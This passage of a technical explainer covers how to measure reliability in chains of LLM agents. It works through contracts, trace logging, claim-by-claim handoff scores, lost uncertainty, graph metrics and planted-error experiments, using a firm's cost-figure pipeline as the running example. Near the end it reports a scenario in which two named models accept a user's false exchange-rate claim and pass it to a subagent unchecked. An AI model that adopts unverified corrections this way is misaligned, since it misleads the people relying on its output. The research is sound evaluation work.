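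Another gap appears when agents rely on each other in a loop. Suppose the writer assumes the reviewer will catch any wrong figure, while the reviewer assumes the writer sends only figures it has checked. If neither checks anything, both assumptions are false, so neither agent has broken its contract. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents trained by trial and error, lets agents rely on one another in this way but requires each to meet its own obligation as part of a joint contract. A simpler remedy for the firm is to have at least one agent compare the figures with the filing, regardless of what the other agents promise.

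### Enforcing a contract

Writing down a promise doesn't make an agent keep it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance for the conditions a program places on a model:

- Prompt-only: the developer tells the model the condition, and nothing verifies it. "Copy the figures exactly" is an example.
- Code-checked: a program tests the condition and rejects or repairs a reply that violates it. The firm could have a script look up the cited page and row and compare the number there with the reader's. If it read the filing correctly, it would catch the 98.
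- Capability-bound: the model can't violate the condition because it lacks the means. A writer with no email tool can't email a draft before approval.

A code check requires a condition that a program can evaluate. In *Signed but Not Safe*, a requirement can be that a setting equals a given whole number, that it is at most a given limit, or that the sum of several settings is at most a given limit. Logical operators such as "and" and "not" can combine these conditions. Such a requirement could specify that both periods last 12 months, but not that the sentence gives a fair impression.

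Even a well-written contract won't hold every time, because agents vary between runs. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) attach a probability to each guarantee and combine the probabilities using the exact multiplication rule from earlier. Contracts make that rule easier to apply because they define good input, so the firm knows which runs to count.

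Their proposal covers three layers of safety checks on a single agent, and they leave extending it to several agents as an open problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general method for verifying an arbitrary arrangement of agents by checking its parts, and it describes contracts for agents with variable outputs as an open challenge. A firm can use contracts now to find missing requirements and decide what to test, but it shouldn't expect them to prove that the chain works.

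### Limits of any specification

Many tasks have no complete list of conditions to satisfy. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot told to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents' wellbeing and bring water if needed. A program can check the time of each visit, but deciding what counts as checking someone's wellbeing takes judgement. Similarly, if the firm asked whether a company was well run, it could write contracts for the figures and quotations in the answer, but not for the verdict. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks where possible and accept scoring against a written rubric elsewhere, though as weaker evidence.

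Several routes may also lead to a correct answer. The analyst could compute (88 − 80) / 80 or 88 / 80 − 1, and a test that allowed only one formula would wrongly reject the other. Contracts avoid this if they specify the result, not the method, but they can still be too strict about the result. Yeadon and colleagues dropped one question on metal fatigue because its reference answer was based on a limit of 10 million cycles, when 1 million was an equally standard choice.

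People also find it harder to agree about steps than about answers. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed in 93% of comparisons on whether the final answer was correct, in 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and in only 43% on the exact step where the first error occurred. A firm that judges steps instead of outputs therefore gets more detailed but somewhat less reliable judgments.

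The specification can be wrong. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They also had seven models look for errors in 82 solutions with wrong answers, first with the true answer supplied and then with the solution's own wrong answer presented as the true one. With the wrong answer as the reference, the share of solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than with no reference. So if the firm's test set listed 22.5% as the right answer for this filing, a judge might do worse with that test set than without it.

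### Six requirements for chain metrics

No single condition or contract covers all of these failures. A set of chain metrics needs to capture six things:

1. Preservation of content. The figures, units, periods and warnings that the task needs should reach each agent that needs them, and a requirement should still be a requirement when it arrives. Scores for handoff fidelity measure this.

2. Provenance of claims. For every claim in the final output, someone should be able to find the passage or calculation it came from. This would expose the cancelling errors, because neither 98 nor 89.1 appears in the filing.

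3. Response to wrong input. The metrics should record whether an agent corrects an error, flags it, passes it on or makes it worse. Neither ordinary tests nor ordinary contracts cover this.

4. Independence of checks. The metrics should show whether a checker relies on different evidence from the agent it checks. Chang and Geng measure how far agents' evidence overlaps, as the number of passages that both cite divided by the number that either cites. They treat growing agreement with shrinking overlap as a sign that agents are giving in to one another. That makes sense in a debate over shared documents, but for a check the reverse can hold, since two agents that reach the same figure from separate sources give stronger evidence than two that read the same page.

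5. Preservation of uncertainty. If the reader writes "98, but the scan is blurred" and the analyst reports a 22.5% rise without comment, the number has survived and the doubt has not. Doubt can also grow along the way, for instance when a writer turns a firm figure into "costs may have risen".

6. Fit with the original task. Someone should compare the final output with what the firm originally asked for, and not only with the last agent's input. If the firm wanted operating costs and the reader extracted total costs, the sentence could match the filing, the calculation and every contract, and still answer the wrong question.

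## Recording the chain and scoring its handoffs

The firm needs a record of what each agent received and passed on, so that it can compare the final sentence with the original request or find where a warning disappeared.

### What the trace has to contain

| What to log | What the firm can learn from it in the run with the misread 98 |
|---|---|
| A run identifier that every handoff carries forward | Which of the day's many steps belong to this run |
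| The exact input and output of each step | That the analyst received 98 and never saw the filing |
| Tool results | Whether the program that turned the filing into text produced 88 or 98 |
| Retrieved sources | Which version of the filing, and which page, the reader opened |
| Versions of the model and the prompt | Whether misreadings began after a change to either |
| Parent links | Which message the analyst worked from |

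The run identifier is easy to lose. Suppose the reader saves its figures to a shared folder and the analyst opens the file an hour later. If the file doesn't contain the identifier, the monitoring software will probably start a new trace, and the firm will have two partial records with nothing to connect them.

The exact input means everything in the agent's context at the moment of the call, including its instructions and earlier messages. The firm should save this text when the call is made, because the harness may have trimmed older messages to make room, and a later reconstruction could include material the agent never had. For the same reason, the firm should keep a copy of each source, not just a link.

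Parent links matter most when the chain isn't a simple line. If the reviewer returns a draft for revision, the trace will contain two writer steps, and only a link shows which draft the reviewer approved. A step that combines several agents' work needs a link to each parent step. Firms that keep only a sample of their records should sample whole runs, since a random tenth of all steps would contain hardly any complete chains.

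### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for such records. A span is a timed record of one operation, and a trace is a tree of spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardizes the names of the fields in an agent's spans, so one analysis program can read traces from different products.

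Every such span must name the operation and the model provider. A span for a call to an agent must also include, where available, the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation's ID, the data source and the requested model. A separate field records the name of the model that replied, which is useful when a general name such as "gpt-4" stands for a series of dated versions. The conventions don't cover everything in the table above.

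The most serious gap for chain metrics is that recording instructions and input messages is opt-in. A default installation can record that the analyst ran, how long it took and how many tokens it used, without recording the 98. Caution is reasonable because messages may be confidential and take up a lot of space. An earlier version logged each message as a separate event, and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports that this made long conversations hard to query. But a firm that wants to score handoffs has to turn on content recording.

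The conventions also have no operation for a handoff. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, an independent proposal, listed workflows, tasks and handoffs as missing and suggested fields for them. OpenTelemetry has since added an operation for running a workflow, but its April 2026 list of operations still has none for handoffs. The tree of spans doesn't show handoffs either, because a span's parent is normally whatever called it. In the firm's system, the script calls all four agents, so their spans all have the script as their parent and nothing in the tree connects the analyst to the reader. The firm would have to add its own field naming the step whose output the analyst used.

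Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, point out that the shape of the tree also depends partly on how developers set up the recording, so a score that counts spans may not be comparable between two firms. They also note that the conventions record what happened without assessing whether it was correct. OpenTelemetry has added an event for evaluation results, so a trace can include a handoff score, but somebody still has to produce that score.

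Even the conversation identifier is required only when it is available, but Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, needs it to group the spans of one agent session. A firm should therefore test that the identifier is still present after all three handoffs before relying on it.

The field names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026, still labels them as in development, and had made no official release there by 21 August. Storing the version of the conventions with each trace would be sensible.

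### Messages and private reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. The next agent usually doesn't receive this text, and the firm may not either, because some providers withhold it or supply only a summary. The conventions gained a field for reasoning tokens in 2026, but it records only the number of tokens, not the text.

Even complete reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, because it may not be faithful in Nwadike and colleagues' sense. Handoff scores should therefore use the messages, since the next agent works from those. Private reasoning can still suggest where to look when a run goes wrong.

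This choice misses any doubt that an agent leaves out of its messages. If the reader's reasoning mentions a blurred digit but its message contains only "98", comparing messages cannot detect the omission.

### Scoring a handoff claim by claim

Handoff fidelity is the degree to which the claims and qualifications the task needs pass unchanged from one agent to the next. In the firm's system, the script forwards each message word for word, so comparing what the analyst sent with what the writer received would always give a perfect score. Claims change when the writer rewords them for the reviewer, so the useful comparison is between the message an agent receives and the message it sends on. If software shortens messages in transit, the firm should also compare the sent and received versions.

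The scoring has four steps:

1. Split both messages into claims, each a single statement that someone could check. "Costs rose by 10%, mainly because of wages" contains two.
2. Mark the incoming claims that the task still needs. It is best to do this before reading the outgoing message, so that its omissions don't influence the choice.
3. Match each needed claim to any outgoing claim on the same point.
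4. Label each needed claim as kept, altered or lost. Then label any outgoing claim that neither matches the input nor follows from it as added without support.

Suppose the firm wants a short paragraph instead of a sentence, and the analyst sends the writer ten claims that the paragraph needs.

| Analyst's message | Writer's draft | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Costs were $80 million last year | Same | Kept |
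| Costs were $88 million this year | Same | Kept |
| Costs rose by 10% | Same | Kept |
| The figures cover operating costs only | Same | Kept |
| Both periods last 12 months | Same | Kept |
| Energy costs fell by $1 million | Same | Kept |
| The company opened a plant in March | Same | Kept |
| Wages account for half of the rise | Wages account for most of the rise | Altered |
| This year's costs include a one-off charge of $3 million | Absent | Lost |
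| The company expects to restate last year's figure | Absent | Lost |
| Absent | Rivals' costs rose by a similar amount | Added |
| Absent | Costs should stabilise next year | Added |

Let n be the number of needed claims, of which k are kept, a altered and l lost. Let m be the number of outgoing claims, of which u are unsupported additions. Then:

intact retention = k / n = 7 / 10 = 70%

alteration = a / n = 1 / 10 = 10%

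loss = l / n = 2 / 10 = 20%

unsupported share = u / m = 2 / 10 = 20%

The first three figures always add up to 100%. The unsupported share is instead a percentage of the claims in the draft, which also happens to contain ten here. If the writer had added five unsupported claims instead of two, that share would be 5 / 13, or 38%, and the other figures would stay the same. The altered claim about wages doesn't count towards the unsupported share, but the analyst's message doesn't support it either, so three of the draft's ten claims are unreliable.

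The 70% score also weights all ten claims equally. Without the one-off charge, costs rose from 80 to 85, or 6.25%, so omitting the charge misleads the client far more than omitting the new plant would. The writer dropped both warnings from this draft. The firm should report warnings separately from other claims.

### Matching claims and interpreting the labels

A program can match figures exactly, but matching wording is harder. One option is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *MASCOT* (2026) applies this to pairs of whole turns in conversations between agents and treats a high rate of entailment as a sign of redundancy. For handoffs, the firm could apply it to single claims. A claim is intact only if the outgoing text entails the incoming claim. If the incoming claim is "costs rose by 10%" and the outgoing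 text says "costs rose", the incoming claim supports the outgoing text, but the outgoing text doesn't entail the incoming claim because it omits the 10%. Automated labels contain errors, so someone should check a sample by hand.

A new claim can be supported by the agent's input. The analyst's job is to turn figures such as 80 and 98 into a 22.5% increase, and a labeller can confirm the calculation from the input. The original figures then count as lost only if a later agent needs them.

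An altered claim may be an improvement. If the analyst had the filing and corrected 98 to 88, the formula would count that as an alteration and lower the retention score, while an analyst that passed on the 98 would keep a perfect score. Where a source is available, the firm should check altered claims against it and count corrections separately.

A good score at one handoff can also hide losses at an earlier one. If the reviewer forwards the draft unchanged, its retention is 100%, because the two lost claims never reached it. The client still gets only seven of the ten claims intact, so the firm should compare the final text with the original list as well as score each handoff.

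*Agentask* (2025) found four main types of error in messages between agents: data gap, signal corruption, referential drift and capability gap. The first two correspond roughly to lost and altered claims. The other two are harder to fit into a claim-by-claim score. In referential drift, "Costs rose this year" can pass through unchanged while the next agent takes "this year" to mean a different year. In a capability gap, the next agent can't do the work even if the message is perfect.

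### Why good summaries lower retention

An agent that summarises has to leave things out. If the analyst sent 60 claims and the writer used three of them in a sentence, retention across all claims would be 5%, even if the sentence was exactly what the client wanted. Counting only needed claims removes much of this problem, but people will disagree about which claims are needed. For example, they may disagree about whether a client who asked how much costs rose needs to know that energy costs fell. If the list of needed claims includes the fall in energy costs, a sensible omission counts as a loss.

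The opposite strategy, copying everything, gives perfect retention but may leave the next agent with more than it can use. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found, on synthetic tasks, that a single compact message can work as well as an exchange of questions and replies, but that even a complete message can be hard for a model to use. To distinguish missing information from a failure to use it, the researchers audited messages and ran controls in which the model had full information. The firm could do something similar by giving the reviewer all ten claims directly. If the reviewer still approved a draft that omitted the one-off charge, a fuller message wouldn't have been enough.

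*What Do Agents Communicate?* found that performance fell significantly when messages between agents lacked reasoning and verification. This is a reason to count the method behind a figure, and whether anyone has checked it, among the needed claims. The retention score is still most useful for comparing versions of the same system on the same task, with the same limit on message length, rather than as a target to maximise.

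### Whether uncertainty survives

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the loss of information about uncertainty between agents to their message format, which reduces a range of possible answers to one. A reader agent that gives 98 a probability close to 1 and a reader agent that gives 98 and 88 similar probabilities may both send "98", so the analyst agent can't tell the two cases apart.

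Measuring an agent's confidence at the end of the chain may not recover an earlier agent's doubt. Emde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Communication* with two agents, a subagent that answered and an orchestrator that relayed the reply. They applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models. The tasks involved recalling facts stored in the model, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed, so rewording can't be the whole explanation.

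They call the weakening of a signal between the agent that produces it and the agent that uses it "vanishing uncertainty". In the firm's chain, the reviewer could be justifiably very confident that the draft matches the analyst's 22.5%, even if the reader was unsure about the 98. The finding concerns numerical estimates of a model's confidence, so it doesn't establish how often a written warning such as "the scan is blurred" disappears.

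*Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports five studies, modelled on the children's game of telephone, in which AI systems passed texts along a chain. Texts that began with different degrees of certainty converged on moderate confidence. So relaying can weaken firm claims as well as remove doubt, and a count of lost warnings would miss the weakened claims.

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that uncertainty in source files such as PDFs and spreadsheets can also change how a system divides and routes its work. For instance, an unreadable table might lead an orchestrator to consult a different source. The final text could then contain no hedge, even though the uncertainty changed the whole run.

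The most direct remedy is for agents to state their uncertainty in the messages they send. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a survey, describes debate systems in which agents attach a confidence value to each answer so that others can weight it accordingly, and systems in which agents list their remaining uncertainties. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* proposes passing doubts along with the output and using them to trigger a retry, a check or a request for clarification. These designs help only if the stated confidence is reasonably accurate. According to Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, most work on uncertainty still concerns single questions and answers, so the accuracy of agents' stated confidence needs much more research.

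The firm can measure the written part itself. If the reader flags a doubtful figure in 40 of 500 runs, and the final text or the reviewer's decision reflects the doubt in 12 of them, the chain has preserved 30% of the flagged doubts. If 23 of the other 460 runs end with a hedge that no source or calculation justifies, the chain has also added unjustified doubt to 5% of the runs in which the reader flagged none.

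### GEMMAS and graph-based scores

Claim matching takes effort for every message. Graph-based scores take less because they describe the pattern of communication and compare whole messages automatically. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) presented an early example, *GEMMAS*, as a way to find inefficiencies that accuracy doesn't reveal. It represents a run as a directed acyclic graph, in which each node is an agent, each arrow shows information passing from one agent to another, and no path leads back to its start.

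The Information Diversity Score, or IDS, measures how different the agents' responses are:

IDS = Σ wᵢⱼ (1 − sᵢⱼ) / Σ wᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the responses of agents i and j. It averages their similarity in wording, measured with TF-IDF (which gives rare words more weight), and in meaning, measured with BERT embeddings (which represent text as lists of numbers). The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if either a direct message or a dependency over time links the agents, 2 if both do, and 0 if neither does. If one pair has weight 2 and similarity 0.6, and another has weight 1 and similarity 0.8, the IDS is (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2) / 3, or 0.33.

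The Unnecessary Path Ratio, or UPR, is the share of communication paths that contribute too little:

UPR = 1 − (necessary paths / all paths)

A path counts as necessary if at least half of the agents on it gave the correct answer. In a line of three agents, A to B to C, where only A is right, there are three paths with at least two agents. The path from A to B is necessary because one of its two agents is right. The path from B to C has none right and the full path has one of three, so neither is necessary. With one necessary path out of three, the UPR is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

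Lee and colleagues' best-known comparison used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Four agents with different roles exchanged messages, and a fifth combined their work into an answer. In the baseline, all four could communicate with one another. The alternative, G-Designer, learned which links between agents to use.

| Measure | Baseline | G-Designer | Relative difference |
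|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.63% | 87.42% | 2.1% higher |
| IDS | 0.39 | 0.44 | 12.8% higher |
| UPR | 0.40 | 0.08 | 80% lower |

The reported differences are 2.1% in accuracy, 12.8% in IDS and 80% in UPR, which is by far the largest. All three are relative. In absolute terms, accuracy differs by 1.8 percentage points and IDS by only 0.05.

Neither score measures whether the chain's conclusion is correct. The IDS formula has no term for correctness, so three agents with three different wrong answers can score higher than three that agree on the right one. One of the four agents in the experiment was assigned to propose plausible wrong solutions, which could raise the IDS without adding anything true.

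The UPR uses the correct answer to check the agents along each path, not the final output. It doesn't test for redundancy directly, since two agents that repeat the same right answer count as a necessary path. Because the UPR needs a reference answer, the firm couldn't calculate it for a new filing.

Lee and colleagues recommend systems with high IDS and low UPR and report that they improve accuracy, but their own results are more mixed. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the system with the highest IDS (0.52) got 67.3% of problems right, while the one with the lowest (0.32) got 83.9%. With Qwen on the maths questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the most accurate of the four systems also had the highest UPR. On another set of maths problems, a system with a UPR of 0.97 was still right 87.1% of the time. The experiments covered only maths and two small models, so the results might differ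 elsewhere, but they give no reason to use either score in place of accuracy.

Later work has tested diversity measures against human judgment. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied agents that generate ideas. Five experts judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse. The Vendi Score, which estimates the number of distinct ideas in a set, matched their judgments in 87% of comparisons. Average distance in meaning, which resembles the BERT half of the IDS, matched them in 81%. This is good evidence that such scores measure diversity, which is a goal when agents are generating ideas but not when they are copying a cost figure.

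Variety among agents doesn't add evidence either. Four differently worded messages about the misread 98 contain no more information about the filing than one. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi prove in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) that, without new signals from outside, a network of agents can't outperform an ideal decision maker with the same information. Real models aren't ideal, so dividing the work among them may still help.

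*ForestBench* (2026) uses the verified correctness of previous runs to assess a new one. It reduces the new run's trace to a graph and compares it with reference graphs from those runs, each scored on verified correctness, simplicity and token use. Nodes and links each count for 40% of the similarity between two graphs, and overall size counts for 20%. The comparison takes milliseconds and needs no further model calls, so it is practical for every run. It could reveal that the script had skipped the reviewer, but it would be much less likely to reveal the misread 98, because that run used the same four agents in the same order as a correct one.

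## Planting errors and following them through a sequence of agents

The firm can measure how often a later agent repairs a wrong input by planting errors, because in ordinary runs it rarely knows which inputs were wrong. Someone takes an old filing whose figures the firm has already checked, changes the 88 in the reader's message to 98, and follows what the other three agents do with it. Engineers call this fault injection and used it on hardware and networks long before there were agents.

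### Choosing an error and a place for it

A planted error should be one that the agents could have made themselves, and it shouldn't stop the run. If the firm deleted the 88, the analyst would probably report a missing figure, and the firm would learn nothing about figures that are wrong but plausible. The best errors to plant are ones like the 15 misreadings the reader made in its own test of 500 figures.

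A language model can also write the errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) asks the model for "a minimal fluent edit" that leaves unrelated content alone. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared model-written faults with rule-based ones in OpenStack, a cloud computing system without agents. The model could produce realistic defects for which nobody had written a rule, but its changes were not guaranteed to be reproducible, typical of real defects, or limited to one thing at a time. A rule such as "raise or lower the figure by 10%" is cruder, but anyone can repeat it. With either method, the firm should record the original value, the new value and where it made the change.

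The firm should insert the error after the sender finishes its message and before the receiver reads it, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *When Messages Go Wrong*. The sender then behaves as usual, and the firm knows exactly where the error began. Another method is to put the error in an agent's instructions. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), the researchers told a booking agent in a travel-planning system to give the wrong destination in every update. This tests how a team copes with a persistently faulty member rather than with one misread figure.

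The firm also has to confirm that each planted error reached its target. Of the 16,200 faults in the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 318 never did, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. If the firm counted such runs as repairs, it would overestimate how well its agents correct errors.

### Running a clean copy

Each run with a planted error needs a matching run without it that uses the same filing, models and prompts. The simplest way to get both is to save one message from the reader agent and send it on twice, once with the correct 88 and once with the planted 98. Without the clean run, the firm might blame the planted error for a failure that would have happened anyway.

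Suppose the firm runs 100 such pairs. The clean copy ends with a correct sentence in 80 of them, and in 60 of those 80 the planted copy ends with a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues define a measure for this, the clean-conditional loss:

clean-conditional loss = pairs where only the planted copy fails / pairs where the clean copy succeeds = 60 / 80 = 75%

The other 20 pairs drop out because the chain got those filings wrong even without the planted error.

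Two runs can also differ by chance. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeated part of their experiment unchanged, and up to 4 of 120 results differed even though the models' randomness was set to its minimum. They compared every effect with that figure. The firm could also run its clean copies twice to see how much the results vary by chance.

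The clean copy of a run may still contain the planted error. In the travel-planning study, the booking agent's history and goals still named the wrong airport in the condition meant to have no errors. Comparing the clean and planted runs step by step can reveal such leaks. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) keeps aligned traces of both runs, but users still have to compare them by hand.

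### Recording what happens to the error

For each agent's output, the firm should record whether the error is present, whether a checker could detect it, whether anyone flagged it and whether anyone corrected it. Here is one possible run:

| Output | Present? | Detectable? | Flagged? | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's message, after planting | Yes, as 98 | Yes, by looking up the figure in the filing | No | No |
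| Analyst's message | Yes, as a 22.5% rise | Yes, by repeating the calculation from the filing | Yes: "unusually large, please check" | No |
| Writer's draft | Yes, as "more than a fifth" | Yes, but the draft no longer gives the figures behind it | No | No |
| Reviewer's approved text | Yes, unchanged | As in the draft | No | No |

The final sentence is false because of the reader's 98, even if that number never appears in a later message. The firm should therefore count an error as present if any claim depends on it. A message can also contain the number without endorsing it, as when the analyst writes "the reader's 98 looks wrong". *From Spark to Fire* (2026) therefore tracks whether each agent has adopted a falsehood rather than whether the agent mentions it. In the travel-planning study, an automated judge counted agents' reports of a teammate's error as the error itself. Instructing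 the judge can help prevent this. *From Local Errors to System Failures* tells its judge to ignore answers that an agent quotes only to reject.

Suppose the firm plants 100 errors. In the final texts, 60 are still present, the correct value has replaced 25, and the other 15 have gone because an agent left out the figure and everything based on it. The reviewer flagged 30 of the 60 that reached it. Then:

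survival rate = errors present in the final output / errors planted = 60%

correction rate = errors replaced by the correct value / errors planted = 25%

detection rate at a stage = errors flagged there / errors planted = 30%

The reviewer caught 50% of the 60 errors that reached it, or 30% of all 100 planted. The firm should report both figures, because the 30% figure would fall if earlier agents omitted or corrected more errors, even if the reviewer were as good as before. The firm also needs the false-alarm rate, which is how often the reviewer objects to a clean copy, because a reviewer that objected to every draft would detect every error.

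### An experiment with 346 altered figures

*The Hallucination Snowball* applied this method to a chain much like the firm's. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer produced a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked it for internal consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 financial questions with known answers, of which 140 produced figures that a program could alter.

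The program planted two or three errors per question, 346 in total, immediately after the researcher finished. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and shifted percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. It skipped numbers that looked like years.

In the first experiment, all four agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Two checkers examined each agent's output separately. One was GPT-4o, which had no source documents and could judge only whether a claim seemed suspicious. The other was a program that compared numbers with the correct values, allowing a difference of 1%.

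| Output checked | GPT-4o | Program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both rates fell most at the first handoff, where the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. At the end, both checkers missed 82 of the 346 errors, or 23.7%. The paper attributes this to errors changing form, from a figure anyone can look up to a derived percentage and then to a confidently worded sentence.

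That is probably part of the explanation, but the rates don't distinguish errors that are hard to detect from errors that are no longer there. All the percentages are shares of the errors planted, and the writer may have left out some of the planted figures. In a later experiment in the same study, only 60.7% of errors were still in the final text when nobody checked it. If the same share had remained here, GPT-4o's 50.9% would amount to 84% of the remaining errors, and it would have become no worse at detecting them. This is only an illustration, since a different model ran the agents in the later experiment and GPT-4o may have flagged the consequences of figures that had disappeared. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, so some of its detections may reflect a tendency to flag text whether or not it contains an error.

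The second experiment gave four other models GPT-4o's task of finding suspicious figures in the researcher's output. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The paper calls the limit structural because no model can reliably spot a plausible wrong number without the source. Dollar amounts were indeed harder to detect (49–86%) than percentages (71–98%), but the gap between the weakest and strongest models shows that the choice of model also matters a great deal. The firm's misread 98 is 11.4% too high. That error is smaller than any the program was set to make to a dollar amount, so it might be harder to spot than most of them.

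The third experiment compared three versions of the chain, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, another had a program check the finished report, and the last had the same program check every handoff and attach corrections for the next agent.

| Result | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
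| Reports free of hallucinations | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. With no check, 210 errors survived, compared with 202 with a check at the end and 56 with a check at every handoff.

### Whether early checking made the difference

The paper concludes that the timing of a team's checks matters more than whether it checks at all. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the end check ran after the last agent had finished and no agent received its findings, so it couldn't correct anything. The version with an end check was therefore the same as the version with no check, and the 2.3-point difference in error survival is presumably chance. A fair test of timing would let the end check return the report to the writer with the correct figures. That might work as well as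 checking early, or it might work less well because errors are harder to match with their sources once they are part of the prose.

The apparent drop in consistency from early checks is also uncertain. The paper reports a drop of 0.51 points compared with the end check. Compared with no check, the drop was only 0.23, which is less than the 0.28 difference between the end-check and no-check versions, whose agents did the same work. The evaluator also had no source documents, so a fluent report built on a wrong figure could score highly.

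The checks also used reference values, which the firm doesn't have for a new filing. A code check that looks up the page and row the reader cited could replace them, but it would sometimes pick the wrong row or misread a scan. The share of errors that survive at the firm will probably be higher than the 16.2% in the experiment.

Three checks also added little to one. They caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors, so the shares that escaped each check were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The paper multiplies these, as in the product rule for accuracies:

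0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

It compares this 10.6% with the survival rate of 16.2% and attributes the difference to rounding and changes of format. But the product predicts the share of errors that pass all three checks, which differs from the survival rate because an agent may omit an error that no check caught. Of the errors, 76.9% were caught by at least one check, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the predicted share.

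The checks tended to miss the same errors. The first missed about 85, and the other two caught only about five of those. If the misses had been independent, the other two would have caught about 48. All three checks were the same program, so if it can't match a figure at one handoff because of how the figure is written, it will probably fail to match it at the next. For the firm, one check right after the reader would be a sensible first step, and a second check should use a different method.

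The survival rate may be too low. An error counted as surviving only if the text contained the planted number or one within 2% of it, so a report that contained the 22.5% rise but not the 98 would count as free of the error. In 87 of the 266 cases that the checks did catch, the next agent removed the wrong value but left a gap instead of using the correct one.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models. Newer models can still accept a wrong figure. In one scenario from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user falsely claimed that an approved exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88 and told the agent to delegate the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 both accepted the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol passed it to a subagent as a simple instruction to edit one number, and the new rate mispriced every euro item in a test of 100 items. A single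 scenario doesn't provide a survival rate, but it shows how an agent can delegate a change without passing on the question of whether the figure is true.

Zhou and colleagues also used newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They found that failures were much easier to overlook when a damaged message still looked normal. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent, meaning they raised no immediate signal. When the final evidence message didn't arrive at all, none of the failures were silent. Some of these failures were due to problems with the evidence rather than a wrong answer. In one example, the final answer was right, but the message lacked three fields that the task required.

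### Scoring the errors that agents make themselves

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Hallucination Cascade*, a study of mostly natural errors. They asked chains of agents to write about ten topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, which produced 1,250 outputs. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent after the first saw the original prompt and all earlier answers, and wrote a revised answer. Some runs had planted errors, but the main results concern errors that the models made on their own.

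The researchers gave each output a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better:

1. They split the output into claims.
2. For each claim, they found the most similar fact in a verified list. The similarity, s, is close to 1 if the claim and the fact mean nearly the same thing. They also measured how closely the claim resembled known types of hallucination, such as invented names. They called this ψ.
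3. They combined the two into a rule-based score, r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ), where λ sets the weight of the known types.
4. A model judged each claim as correct, an unsupported inference, a fabrication, a contradiction or inconsistent with its context. The researchers converted its probabilities for these labels into one probability of hallucination.
5. They averaged each score over all claims and combined the averages, giving the rule-based one a weight w and the judge's a weight 1 − w. The weight w was larger when the claims matched the verified facts closely and consistently.

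For a single claim with s = 0.8, ψ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the rule-based score is (0.2 + 0.15) / 1.5, or 0.23. If the judge's score is 0.4 and w is 0.6, the final score is 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.30.

This approach would work less well for the firm than for questions about photosynthesis. "Costs rose by 10%" and "costs rose by 22.5%" are almost the same sentence, so a measure of similarity in meaning would probably give the false one a high score for support.

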